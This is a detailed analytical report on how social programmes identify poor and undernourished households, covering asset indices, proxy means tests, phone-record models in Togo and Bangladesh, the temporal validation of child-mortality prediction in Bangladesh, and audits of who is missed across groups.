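Yes-or-no coding can also understate how closely assets are related. Suppose the richer half of households own a refrigerator and all but the poorest 16% own a radio. Both goods follow wealth perfectly, but the correlation between owning them is only about 0.4. Martel and colleagues showed this with simulated data. They proposed an index that ranks categories such as floor types from cheapest to most expensive, estimates the correlation between the underlying quantities, and adds the second principal component, which seems to capture rural wealth. They applied it to surveys including Mozambique's, where they could compare it with household spending. Every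 asset then raised the score, and the new index sorted households into fifths that matched the spending fifths more closely than the standard index's did.

A single component also leaves out most of the differences between households. It accounts for 62.5% of the variation in the example, but the example has only three households. *Child Mortality Inequalities and Linkage with Sanitation Facilities in Bangladesh* reports a share of about 18% in Bangladesh's 2004 survey, and *Comparison of two approaches for measuring household wealth via an asset-based index* reports 20% to 30% in villages in the Chinese province of Hunan.

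Many of the poorest households may own none of the listed items and therefore have identical scores, a problem known as clumping. If 300 of 1,000 households share the lowest score and the programme has 200 places, the programme cannot use the index to choose among the 300. Truncation occurs when scores are spread out but over too narrow a range to separate the poor from the very poor. Adding cheaper items to the list helps with both problems. The Bangladeshi scores showed no clumping, so the problem depends on the questions and the population.

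The fifths also rank households only against others in the same survey. *Correlates of poor self-rated health among school-going adolescent girls in urban Varanasi* gives the example of an area where 15% of households are below the poverty line. The two poorest fifths still contain 40% of households, so a programme that treats them as poor would include many families that are not poor. Analysts also cannot compare scores between countries if they calculate each country's weights separately. In *Learning equity requires more than equality*, a study of schooling in five developing countries, each country's index had its own items and weights.

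Finally, because assets change slowly, a programme that used the index in an emergency would be ranking families by how they lived before it.

### Predicting consumption

A proxy means test takes its weights from consumption data instead of from the correlations between possessions. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests in social programmes. The formula comes from a regression:

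ln(consumption per person) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e.

The x's are observable traits, the b's are their weights, and e is whatever the traits fail to explain. Consumption enters as a logarithm, so each trait changes the prediction by a percentage. An invented formula for consumption in dollars a day might be

1.20 − 0.12 × members + 0.30 × cement floor + 0.35 × electricity + 0.25 × head finished primary school.

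A family of six with none of the three advantages scores 1.20 − 0.72 = 0.48, so its predicted consumption is exp(0.48) = $1.62 per person. A family of four with a cement floor scores 1.02, or $2.77. With a cut-off of $1.90, the programme accepts the first family and rejects the second. Goats would get a positive weight here if families with goats consumed more than otherwise similar families without them.

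Officials must be able to check the traits, because households may hide assets to qualify. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) collected the predictors from tests in use and sorted them into six groups: household make-up, education and skills, assets, livelihoods, location and community features. It dropped some that governments had used but that are hard to verify, including total income, fertiliser use and measures of food insecurity. A nutrition programme that follows the same rule leaves out food insecurity, the predictor closest to its purpose.

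### Why the poorest look less poor than they are

Two families may have the same house, the same number of children and the same schooling, even though one has just lost its only wage. The formula predicts the average consumption of similar families for both, so it overstates the consumption of the poorer family and understates that of the richer one. Across a whole population, this pulls predictions towards the average.

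The size of the pull follows from the regression. Let y be a household's log consumption, p its prediction and e = y − p the error. Ordinary regression makes p and e uncorrelated in the survey sample, so

Cov(p, y) = Var(p) = R² × Var(y),

where R² is the share of the variation in y that the formula explains. Dividing by Var(y) gives the slope of predictions against actual values, which is R². A household whose log consumption is 1 below the mean therefore gets, on average, a prediction only R² below it.

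If a household consumes 37% as much as a typical one, a model with an R² of 0.53 would predict that it consumes about 59% as much, which is 1.6 times its actual consumption. If actual and predicted consumption followed normal curves on the log scale, the model would place only about 12% of households below a line that 20% actually fall below.

A programme can avoid that shortfall by accepting the households with the lowest 20% of predictions, whatever their level, because squeezing all the predictions together does not change their order. The order is still wrong in many places because 47% of the variation in consumption remains unexplained.

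### Results from nine African countries

Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, who also traced undernourished people across Africa's wealth distribution, tested the proxy means test in *A Poor Means Test?* (2016; journal version 2018). They used World Bank surveys from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. Their basic test used the kinds of facts that programmes usually collect: toilets, building materials, cooking fuel, household size and make-up, religion, region, and the sex, education and occupation of the head. They could not use each household's village as a predictor, because the surveys covered only some villages and there were no data to estimate weights for the others.

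R² averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.32 in Ethiopia to 0.64 in Burkina Faso. Among the poorest fifth of households, predicted consumption was about 50% to 100% above actual consumption. The researchers set two poverty lines, at the consumption levels below which 20% and 40% of people fell. They counted errors in two ways, accepting either everyone predicted to be below the line or exactly the lowest 20% or 40% of predictions.

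| Average for the basic test | Inclusion error | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone predicted below the 20% line | 48% | 81% |
| Everyone predicted below the 40% line | 31% | 36% |
| Lowest 20% of predictions | 51% | 51% |
| Lowest 40% of predictions | 32% | 32% |

If everyone received help, 80% of recipients would be above the lower line and 60% above the higher one. Compared with helping everyone, the test cut inclusion errors by two fifths at the lower line and by about half at the higher one. But at the lower line it classified only 8% of people as poor and missed four out of five poor people. In Mali it classified only one household as poor, and that household was not poor.

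More data helped only a little. Nearly doubling the number of predictors raised R² in every country, but the test still missed well over half of the poorest 20% at the fixed line. Where surveys recorded food insecurity and recent shocks, adding these made almost no difference, so excluding them because they are hard to verify loses little accuracy. Fitting the formula only to households with children under five, the group that most nutrition programmes want to reach, improved results modestly.

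Quantile regression, set at the poverty rate, estimates the 20th percentile of consumption among households with the same traits instead of their average. At the lower line it cut exclusion error from 81% to 19%, but inclusion error rose to 62%. Together these rates imply that it accepted about 42% of the population. When Brown and colleagues made both methods select exactly 20% of the population, each had an error rate of 51%. Quantile regression had reached more of the poor by accepting more people, without ranking households any better.

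The researchers also simulated cash payments. They gave each country a budget just large enough to end poverty at the lower line if officials had known everyone's consumption, and shared it equally among the people each method selected. Most methods reduced the poverty rate from 20% to about 16%. On average, the basic test did only slightly better than giving everyone the same small sum, and in a third of the countries it did worse.

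A demographic scorecard did almost as well as the formula. It paid a household for each child, up to three, and for each member who was elderly, widowed, disabled or orphaned. Officials can explain this rule in a sentence, and it needs no consumption survey. It would also pay for children in better-off households, where many undernourished children live. When payments came one or two years after the first survey, the poverty rate after the payments in the five countries with repeat surveys was about 19% under the proxy means test, and the simple rules did as well or better.

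The simulations measured consumption poverty and left out the cost of running each scheme, so they do not show which method would prevent more stunting. They still weaken the case for a complicated formula whose only advantage is finding slightly more poor families.

### Errors in the consumption data

Researchers use the survey's consumption figures as the truth, both to fit the test's weights and to count its errors. But respondents forget purchases, and one person often cannot say what the rest of a large family ate. An experiment in Tanzania made it possible to measure these reporting errors by randomly assigning more than 4,000 households to one of eight ways of recording consumption. Some kept diaries, and others answered questions about periods from a week to a year.

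*A very poor means test?* (Gazeaud, 2020) compared formulas trained on the most reliable of these records with formulas trained on the others. At a poverty line of $1.25 a day, the less reliable data raised targeting errors by 10% to 34%. When the programme selected a fixed share of households, such as the poorest 30%, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. Unreliable consumption data seem to shift the level of the predictions more than their order, so a programme that fills a fixed number of places is partly protected.

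The errors affect some families more than others. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, trained one formula on the Tanzanian diaries and another on the recall interviews, then applied both to the same households. The recall formula classified 53% as poor, against 39% for the diary formula. Because recall understates consumption most in large households, the recall formula scores them as poorer than they are, and a small household with the same true consumption gets lower priority. A young couple with one underweight baby, for example, could lose a place this way.

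Dietrich and colleagues also estimated the welfare lost to these mistakes, counting money as worth more to poorer households. They divided a fixed budget among everyone classified as poor and measured how far the result fell short of perfect targeting. The recall formula increased this loss by up to five percentage points, partly because it spread the money over more people. The gap between the two formulas was about eight percentage points for smaller households and under three for larger ones.

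Survey season had a similar effect in Malawi, where interviewers worked throughout a year. Poverty was 61% among households interviewed in the harvest period and 69% among those interviewed in the lean season. The researchers trained a formula on each season and tested both on the same harvest-period households. The lean-season formula overstated poverty by 16 percentage points. The two formulas gave different results for 16% of smaller households but only 5% of larger ones.

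Households with no usable consumption record are another weakness. *Predicting Poverty* (2025) notes that studies of proxy means tests rarely discuss missing data and tend to assume it does no harm. If surveyors more often fail to interview the poorest or most remote families, those families will be underrepresented in the data used to fit the formula.

### What machine learning adds

Machine-learning methods can find combinations of traits that a plain regression overlooks, but they have added little accuracy when applied to the traits that proxy means tests normally use. In Malawi, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, raised R² from 0.58 to 0.62 and the share of households correctly classified from 80% to 81%. In Tanzania, it raised R² from 0.54 to 0.56 and left the share correctly classified at 75%. The main limit on accuracy seems to be the information in the questionnaire.

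Gonzales Martinez and Cooray reported a larger gain in Indonesia, using national household surveys with about 1.5 million records. They grouped neighbouring districts into 4, 6 or 12 clusters and fitted a separate model in each, drawing on information from neighbouring places. Exclusion error fell from 28% to 20%, but the two figures come from different kinds of model.

The 28% exclusion error came from an ordinary linear regression, whose inclusion error was also 28%. The 20% came from a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each trait separately as evidence that a household is poor, and its inclusion error was about 43%. These rates imply that naive Bayes classified about 56% of households as poor, compared with 40% for the regression. As with quantile regression in Africa, much of the fall in exclusion came from accepting more people. With the same spatial treatment, the linear regression's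 exclusion error stayed at 28% and its inclusion error rose to 32%. In data that ran to 2021, the best spatial model had an exclusion error of 24%, compared with 27% without the spatial step. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that spatial modelling would improve a list with a fixed number of places.

### Phone records in Togo

Phone records contain information that no questionnaire collects. When the pandemic reached Togo in 2020, the government had no registry of poor households. Its emergency cash programme, Novissi, first served people around the capital whose voter registration listed an informal occupation. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped the government extend it to the countryside, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They used satellite-based estimates of wealth to find the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's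 smallest administrative units. Within those cantons, they ranked mobile subscribers using a model that estimated poverty from phone use and was trained on a survey matched to phone records.

The money covered 29% of people in those cantons. The phone model missed 53% of the poorest 29%. Choosing whole prefectures, which are larger than cantons, would have missed 61%, and choosing cantons would have missed 67%. The original rule about informal work would have missed 78%, more than a lottery. Interviewers could not measure consumption by telephone, so these figures compare each method with a proxy means test, which captured only 48% of the variation in consumption. People without a mobile phone could not receive the payments.

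The researchers also simulated a nationwide programme, using a field survey from 2018–2019 that did measure consumption. The phone model missed 50% of the poorest 29%, while a freshly fitted proxy means test missed 37%. Aiken and colleagues warn that a real test would do worse as it aged. The phone model's precision also fell, by 10% to 14%, when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old. That was nearly as much as the phone model had gained over geographic targeting. Phone data therefore suit a government that needs a list quickly and has no registry, provided that it can survey people just before it pays them.

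### Phones, neighbours and formulas in Bangladesh

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared phone data with its two main alternatives, a proxy means test and community ranking, in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. The charity GiveDirectly was giving about $300 to each of 22,000 households there and aimed to reach the poorest 21%. The researchers measured consumption in about 5,000 households, fitted a proxy means test with 45 traits, and computed 1,578 statistics from the phone records of those who consented. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, 12 to 25 residents met to agree which households were worst off. The researchers trained the formulas on three quarters of the surveyed households, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

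The table sets the recall of each method beside the nationwide figures from Togo.

| Share of the poorest whom each method selected | Togo, poorest 29% | Bangladesh, poorest 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 63% | 52% |
| Short poverty scorecard | 60% | 42% |
| Asset index | 54% | 40% |
| Phone records | 50% | 32% |
| Community meeting | – | 26% |
| Small areas | 48% | 24% |
| Lottery | 29% | 21% |

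The proxy means test did best in both countries. In Bangladesh, an ordinary regression version reached 51%, one point less than the best machine-learning version. A random forest, another method that combines decision trees, reached 48%. Adding phone data or community rankings to the test did not improve it. Phone data did worse in Bangladesh than in Togo, probably in part because the Bangladeshi households came from one fairly uniform area.

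Even an asset index built without consumption data identified more of the poorest than the phone records did, both across Togo and in Cox's Bazar. But in Togo's 100 poorest cantons it identified only 30% of the poorest, about the same as a lottery. An index that separates rich from poor across a country may therefore be nearly useless within its poorest areas.

Screening costs can change which targeting method does the most good. In Bangladesh, the proxy means test cost about $1.25 per household screened, while adding a household to the phone-based method cost almost nothing. Aiken and colleagues estimated that the proxy means test still did more good for GiveDirectly's programme, which had about $50 for each household it screened. At Bangladeshi prices, phone data would be the better choice only if the budget were below about $4 per household screened. In Togo, the researchers assumed a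 screening cost of $4, and phone data did slightly more good.

The methods also chose different kinds of family. The researchers compared households with the same consumption and looked at what else made selection more likely:

- The proxy means test favoured large households and those with younger heads.
- Phone records favoured households that owned a phone but made few calls and texts, and those whom their neighbours knew less well. Households without a phone came last by design, although in this area they were no poorer than the others.
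- Community meetings favoured widows and widowers.

The formula favours large households partly because it gives household size a heavy weight, so among families that consume the same amount per person, the larger ones tend to have lower predictions. Unlike the community meetings, the proxy means test and the phone model also favoured families that spent a larger share of their budget on food, a common sign of living close to subsistence. That may make the two formulas better suited to food aid, but the study measured every method against consumption, so it cannot show which one finds more undernourished people.

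Residents may have based their choices on things they knew about particular families that no questionnaire records, and they may have meant something other than low consumption by poverty. Follett and Henderson (2022), in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*, examined community rankings from Burkina Faso and Indonesia and found that residents gave household traits very different weights from those in a proxy means test, often with the opposite sign. Follett and Henderson then trained a formula on the rankings instead of on consumption. It predicted the residents' choices with fewer errors than a proxy means test makes in predicting spending.

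## Testing the model on later surveys and in each region

Most of the error rates quoted so far come from formulas fitted to some households in a survey and tested on others in the same survey. But a programme fits its formula to an old survey and applies it years later to families in every region. Researchers can imitate this by testing a model on a later survey and counting its mistakes in each region, but few who predict undernutrition have done so.

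### What a random split leaves out

Researchers usually test a model on a random split of a survey's records, fitting it to 80% of them and counting its errors on the other 20%. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits until every record has been used once for testing. Both methods show whether a model has only memorised its training data.

In a random split, the withheld families answered the same questions in the same months, after the same harvest, as the families used for training. Survey teams also interview households in clusters, so neighbours, and often brothers and sisters, end up in both the training and test data. These similarities make the test easier than using the model in practice. Some researchers also pool several survey rounds before splitting them. A model can then be trained on records from 2022 and tested on records from 2014, although no official in 2014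 could have had the later data.

In temporal validation, researchers train the model on earlier rounds and test it on a later one that played no part in building it.

### One model, four tests

Fahim, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction*, measured how much the results depend on the choice of test. They used the 2011, 2014, 2017 and 2022 rounds of Bangladesh's DHS, with data on 33,962 children, of whom 1,290 had died before age five. The models predicted death using 26 facts, including the mother's age and schooling, the household's wealth fifth, the division (one of Bangladesh's eight main regions), care during pregnancy and birth, the order and spacing of births, and the baby's size.

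The researchers compared a small neural network, gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted traits and turns the total into a probability. They ran four tests on each model and kept everything else the same. The table gives the results for the neural network.

| Test | Training data | Test data | AUROC | Number needed to screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of all four rounds | 27,169 births, all years | 6,793 births, all years | 0.775 | 5.6 |
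| The same, with less training data | 14,380 births, all years | The same 6,793 births | 0.768 | 5.7 |
| Later survey | 14,380 births, 2011 and 2014 | 11,538 births, 2022 | 0.730 | 7.6 |
| Random split of 2022 alone | 9,230 births, 2022 | 2,308 births, 2022 | 0.669 | 11.0 |

The number needed to screen is the number of children a programme must follow up to reach one who would otherwise die. It equals 1 divided by precision. The figures here are for a programme that follows up the 10% of children with the highest predicted risk.

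For the later-survey test, the researchers used the 2017 round to choose the network's design and adjust its probabilities, so no record from 2022 influenced the model. Following up the 10% of children with the highest predicted risk would have meant following 1,154 children, including 152 of the 355 who died. This gives a recall of 43% and a precision of 13%, or one death for every 7.6 children followed. Choosing the same number of children at random would have found about 36 of the deaths.

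Logistic regression also found 152 deaths, and the boosted trees found 149. The three models' AUROCs differed by at most 0.015 within any one test, while each model's AUROC varied by about 0.1 between tests. The automated search used to design the neural network therefore had no practical benefit for a programme.

The choice of test could change a budget considerably. A ministry would actually need to follow up 1,154 children to find 152 deaths. If it relied on the random split of all four rounds, it would expect to follow up only about 850. If it relied on the split of 2022 alone, it would expect to follow up nearly 1,700 and might abandon the idea.

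### Why the four results differ

The eight-year gap between the 2014 and 2022 surveys does not appear to explain the lower result. Fahim and colleagues compared the model trained on 2011 and 2014 with a model trained on a random split of all four rounds, using the 2,387 children from the 2022 survey in that split's test set. The two models' AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other, a difference well within chance, so including 2022 data in training brought no detectable gain.

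The researchers conclude that the gaps in AUROC come largely from which children are in each test set. About two thirds of the children in the pooled test set came from the three earlier surveys, when deaths were more common and seem to have been easier to predict. Random splits of the 2011 and 2014 rounds alone gave AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.753.

The same check casts doubt on the lowest figure in the table, 0.669. The model trained on the old surveys did about equally well on the same 2,308 children, with a difference of only 0.011, although it had scored 0.730 on the whole 2022 survey. These children were a random fifth of that survey, and the deaths among them may have been harder to predict. Only 71 of them had died, and by a standard approximation an AUROC from so few deaths has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. Fahim and colleagues partly attribute the low figure to the smaller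 and narrower training sample, but their comparison gives that explanation little support.

The rise in workload has a different cause, which also matters for household scores. Precision depends on how common need is:

precision = recall × share in need ÷ coverage.

In the pooled test set, 3.8% of the children had died and recall was 47.3%. In 2022, 3.1% had died and recall was 42.8%. The number of children the programme would have to follow up per death rose from 5.6 to 7.6. If recall had stayed at 47.3%, the fall in the death rate would still have raised this number to 6.9, so about two thirds of the rise comes from the fall in deaths and the rest from weaker ranking. Similarly, a food programme that keeps its number of places while poverty falls will make more inclusion errors, even if its score ranks families just as well.

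The model's ranking held up far better than the phone-based model's ranking in Togo, which lost precision within about 18 months. The risks associated with birth order and birth spacing probably change little from one decade to the next, whereas people change how they use their phones.

The predicted probabilities need a separate check. The researchers gave deaths extra weight in training because they were rare, which made the predicted risks far too high, so they rescaled the risks using the 2017 survey. This reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, from 0.151 to 0.029, where 0 is perfect. Forecasting 3.1% for every child would have scored almost the same, 0.030. The scores for single divisions, from 0.021 in Khulna to 0.042 in Sylhet, are also close to what forecasting each division's own death rate for every child would give. The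 Brier score therefore gives a ministry little assurance that it can add up the probabilities to set regional quotas. Deaths fell from 4.0% of births in the 2017 data to 3.1% in 2022, so the ministry should compare predicted and observed totals in each division.

### Results by division

Fahim and colleagues also calculated the AUROC for each division in 2022, using the model trained on the 2011 and 2014 surveys. The table lists the divisions from poorest to richest.

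| Division | Children | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mymensingh | 1,381 | 43 | 31.1 | 0.735 |
| Rangpur | 1,345 | 50 | 37.2 | 0.725 |
| Barisal | 1,276 | 43 | 33.7 | 0.730 |
| Sylhet | 1,393 | 63 | 45.2 | 0.753 |
| Chittagong | 1,965 | 58 | 29.5 | 0.725 |
| Rajshahi | 1,167 | 28 | 24.0 | 0.756 |
| Khulna | 1,280 | 29 | 22.7 | 0.700 |
| Dhaka | 1,731 | 41 | 23.7 | 0.667 |

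The two richest divisions have the lowest AUROCs, and the correlation between a division's average wealth and its AUROC is −0.63. The researchers suggest that household traits explain fewer deaths where mortality is low. In poorer divisions, many children die from causes linked to poverty and poor sanitation, which a household survey can partly detect. In richer divisions, a larger share of the remaining deaths may come from birth defects or delivery complications, which the survey does not record.

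The explanation is plausible, but eight divisions are too few to establish it. To see how often chance would produce such a pattern, Fahim and colleagues shuffled the model's predictions among the children 5,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time. In 95% of the shuffles it fell between −0.72 and 0.70, a range that includes the observed value. About one shuffle in ten produced a correlation at least as strong as the observed one in either direction (two-sided p = 0.099). When they averaged wealth over the whole study period, the correlation was −0.75. They treat the pattern as a hypothesis for larger studies to test.

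The number of deaths limits the comparison even more. With 28 to 63 deaths per division, each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.07 to ±0.11. Dhaka's true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.76, a range that includes the estimates for all the other divisions. The eight AUROCs have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the model ranked children equally well everywhere, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.04 or more.

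Rajshahi does not fit the explanation either. It is the third-richest division and its death rate is almost the same as Dhaka's, but it has the highest AUROC. When the divisions are ranked by wealth and AUROC, the correlation weakens to about −0.40, and without Dhaka it is only about −0.11. The pattern therefore depends heavily on Dhaka division.

Even a real gap in AUROC might not reflect different causes of death. AUROC tends to fall when people in a group are similar, because the model has less to distinguish them by. This is probably why Togo's asset index failed within the poorest cantons.

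Fahim and colleagues propose using risk scores to prioritise home visits and nutrition support in the poorer divisions, and putting more emphasis on the quality of health care in places like Dhaka. Better hospital care may be worth paying for anyway, but these AUROCs are too uncertain to justify treating the divisions differently. Even if the AUROCs were equal, a single national cut-off could miss more children in one division than in another. Every division also supplied training data, so the results do not show how the model would perform in a region it was not trained on.

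### What a model of child deaths can say about nutrition support

The model predicts deaths, and a nutrition programme could act on only some of them. In the Bangladeshi data, 71% of the deaths occurred in the first 28 days of life and 91% in the first year. If the same shares held in 2022, only about 100 of the 355 deaths came after the first 28 days. A household ration that arrives weeks after registration, or a supplement that starts at six months, would be too late for most of the children who died.

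Better nutrition during pregnancy might prevent some early deaths, but a programme could not use this model to choose which mothers to support. Some of the model's predictors, such as the baby's size and the place of delivery, are known only after birth, so the researchers limit its use to the period after delivery. A programme would have to score each baby within days of birth and send a health worker at once, which is a task for postnatal care.

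The researchers also removed groups of predictors to see which ones mattered:

- Without the mother's age and education, the household's wealth and its urban or rural location, the AUROC fell only from 0.730 to 0.716.
- Without birth order, birth spacing and the other facts about births, it fell to 0.638.
- Without the facts about health care, it rose slightly, to 0.737.

So the traits closest to those in a wealth index or a proxy means test added little once the model had the birth history. Wealth may still matter for survival. Poorer and less educated mothers tend to have more children, closer together, so the birth history can stand in for wealth when wealth is missing. The score of 0.638 is a more direct measure of how well household traits predict death, because that model had only those traits and health care data. It ranked children by risk of death only a little better than chance.

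Even the contribution of birth history may be overstated. The survey recorded how many children each mother had at the time of the interview. Parents who lose a baby may soon have another, so a high number of births could partly be a result of the death. A programme scoring a newborn would not have information about later births.

Another difficulty is that a baby who was three months old at the interview counts as a survivor, although the child could still die before age five. When the researchers kept all the deaths but included only living children aged four or older, the AUROC fell to 0.662. That comparison had just 901 living children, but it suggests that the model is worse at distinguishing children who die from those who survive early childhood than the main result implies.

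For nutrition support, the study is more useful as a guide to testing models than as a tool for choosing families. Researchers could run the same four tests on a model trained to predict stunting, and its errors would then be directly relevant to who should receive food.

### Models that predict undernutrition itself

Researchers have trained many models on children's body measurements, usually with one survey for both training and testing. Bastola and Li (2026), in *Deep learning approaches show promise for predicting childhood malnutrition*, compared 16 models on a 2019 survey of 6,416 children in Nepal. They counted children as malnourished if they were stunted, wasted or underweight for their age, and 43% of the sample were. The best AUROC was 0.64, and logistic regression matched it. The best model classified 62% of children correctly, while labelling every child well nourished would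 have been right for 57%. Bastola and Li call the performance modest and want further validation before anyone uses such models in practice.

*Prediction of undernutrition and identification of its influencing predictors among under-five children* (Islam, Kibria and colleagues, 2024) used Bangladesh's 2017–18 DHS and a random 80/20 split. The best model had an AUROC of 0.802 for stunting but only 0.622 for wasting, which fits the weaker link between wasting and household wealth in the African surveys. Its accuracy for wasting was 76%, but labelling every child as not wasted would have been 91.5% accurate, because only 8.5% of the children were wasted.

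The paper's other figures for wasting are inconsistent. It reports a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%, which would imply an accuracy of about 97% if 8.5% of the tested children were wasted, but the accuracy it reports is 76%. At least one of these figures must measure something other than how well the model found wasted children in a normal sample, so a programme could not use them to plan.

*Predicting and identifying factors associated with undernutrition among children under five years* (Anku and Duah, 2024) reported AUROCs of up to 100% using data from a 2017 survey in Ghana. The predictors included each child's weight, height, age and sex, which determine whether a child is stunted, wasted or underweight. A health worker with those measurements can identify undernutrition from a growth chart, so the result is not evidence that a model could find undernourished children whom nobody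 has measured.

The fourth study used Ethiopia's 2016 DHS. In *Machine learning algorithms for predicting undernutrition among under-five children in Ethiopia* (2022), Bitew, Sparks and Nyarko trained five models on 70% of the records and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for stunting was between 63% and 68%, compared with about 62% from labelling no child stunted. Accuracy for wasting reached 88%, compared with 90% from labelling no child wasted. They dropped records with missing answers, which cut the sample from 9,471 children to 6,863 and may have left out many poor or remote families.

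| Study | Survey | Test | Best result | Model results by region or group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastola and Li | Nepal, 2019 | Cross-validation within one survey | AUROC 0.64 | None |
| Islam and colleagues | Bangladesh, 2017–18 | Random 80/20 split | AUROC 0.80 for stunting, 0.62 for wasting | None |
| Anku and Duah | Ghana, 2017 | 70/30 split | AUROC 1.00, using the child's own measurements | None |
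| Bitew and colleagues | Ethiopia, 2016 | 70/30 split | Accuracy 68% for stunting, 88% for wasting | None |

All four papers describe large differences in undernutrition between regions. In Bangladesh, 41% of children in Sylhet were stunted, compared with 25% in Dhaka. Undernutrition also differed by wealth in Nepal, where 54% of children in the poorest fifth of households were malnourished, compared with 26% in the richest. None of the papers reports how many undernourished children its model missed in each region or wealth group, so a ministry could not tell from them whether a model fails in the places with the most need.

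The data would support such a comparison, at least for stunting, which is far more common than death. The 2017–18 survey included 206 stunted children in Khulna, while the 2022 mortality data recorded only 29 deaths there. If cross-validation put each child in the test set once, the margin of error for Khulna's AUROC would be about 0.04 rather than 0.11.

Weak results are typical of this work. Rao, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning in Predicting Child Malnutrition*, combined 11 studies that used DHS data, six of them from Bangladesh. Accuracy for stunting averaged 69%, and the four studies that reported an AUROC averaged 0.69. Results varied greatly between studies, and Rao and colleagues found signs that weak results may have gone unpublished, so these averages could be too high.

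Waqo, Woldemedihn and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-enhanced modeling approach for optimally predicting household level food insecurity*, tested their models on later data, though they predicted food insecurity instead of body measurements. They trained the models on 3,051 Ethiopian households from the third round of a telephone survey and tested them on 2,688 households from the sixth. Performance fell only slightly, with an AUROC of about 0.70. This was an easier test than the one in Bangladesh because the rounds were much closer together and the survey called households repeatedly, so many of the families in the test had probably also supplied training data. The study counted a household as food insecure if it answered yes to at least one of eight questions. About 60% of households qualified, too many for most programmes to serve.

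### Whether later surveys will exist

Testing a model on a later survey requires one with the same questions, and the DHS lost its main funder in early 2025. The US government ended a $236.8 million contract due to run until 2029, which halted more than two dozen surveys, according to *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026). The cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys in all, according to Abdel Ghany's (2026) *Written evidence* to a committee of the UK Parliament.

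New survey rounds are still coming, but on a smaller scale. The Gates Foundation gave $39 million in July 2025 to keep the data archive open and finish some surveys, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. By May 2026, the programme had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). According to Abdel Ghany, the emergency money pays to complete surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries and runs out in June 2028. A United Nations task force plans to report on longer-term arrangements in March 2027.

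The effects will differ between countries. In mid-2026, The DHS Program listed ten datasets that it expected to release within six months, including surveys from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo but none from Bangladesh, Nepal, Ghana or Ethiopia. Some governments have delayed their surveys for lack of money, so their programmes may have to use a formula for longer before anyone can check it. The studies in Nepal and Ghana used the Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey, which UNICEF supports, and new rounds of that survey could also be used to check a formula.

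Jerving reported that the programme has also paused the regular revision of its core questionnaire. This makes it harder to collect new kinds of information, but it helps with testing, because a model can only be compared across rounds that ask the same questions in the same way.

Bastola and Li list separate studies that predicted child undernutrition from Bangladesh's 2014, 2017–18 and 2022 surveys. Without waiting for the next survey, researchers could train a model on the two earlier rounds, test it on the 2022 data and report how many stunted children it misses in each division.

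## Comparing who is missed across groups

Two programmes with the same exclusion error may leave out very different families. An audit by group shows which families each programme misses. It requires only a survey that measured need, the programme's own formula and its current cut-off, so there is no need to build a new model.

### Setting up the audit

Auditors score each surveyed household as the programme would and apply the programme's cut-off to see who would get a place. They then compare the results with measured need in each group. Using the actual cut-off matters because the size of the gaps between groups depends on coverage. A formula that misses poor pensioners at 10% coverage may reach most of them at 40%.

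An audit should compare groups for whom the facts in the formula may indicate a different level of wealth, and groups that officials may have neglected before. It should compare regions, and urban with rural areas, because a concrete floor is weaker evidence of wealth in a town than in a village. Elderly people and widows may live in a decent house that an earlier income paid for. Household size should be included because formulas weigh it heavily. Ethnic minorities may face discrimination, and displaced families may have lost their land but kept their schooling, which raises their scores. Officials should name the groups before seeing results, because among thirty groups one or two will show a gap by chance.

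For each group, auditors report recall, precision, calibration and the selection rate, which is the share of the group's households that get a place. They check calibration within score bands, especially near the cut-off.

A selection rate is hard to judge without knowing what share of each group needs help. If 40% of rural households and 10% of urban ones need help, a programme that selects 20% of each will miss at least half of the rural households in need, while having enough places for every urban household in need.

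Comparisons by household size also depend on how the survey defines need. Suppose a family of six spends $9 a day and a couple spends $4. Per person, the family spends $1.50 and the couple $2, so the family is poorer. But large households share rent, fuel and cooking pots, so some statisticians divide by the square root of household size instead. The family's figure is then $3.67 and the couple's $2.83, so the couple is poorer. An audit that uses only spending per person may therefore find that a formula serves large families correctly, even though it neglects small ones under another reasonable definition.

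### Two groups under one cut-off

In this example, groups A and B each have 1,000 households, 200 of them in need, and the programme has 400 places. A single cut-off selects 300 households in A and 100 in B. The last two columns of the table show the result of then moving 80 places from A to B.

| | A, one cut-off | B, one cut-off | A, after the move | B, after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 300 | 100 | 220 | 180 |
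| Selected and in need | 140 | 50 | 110 | 74 |
| Precision | 47% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| Recall | 70% | 25% | 55% | 37% |

Under the single cut-off, a family in need has a 70% chance of being listed if it is in group A and a 25% chance if it is in group B. An official who compared only precision would miss this difference, because precision is about the same in both groups.

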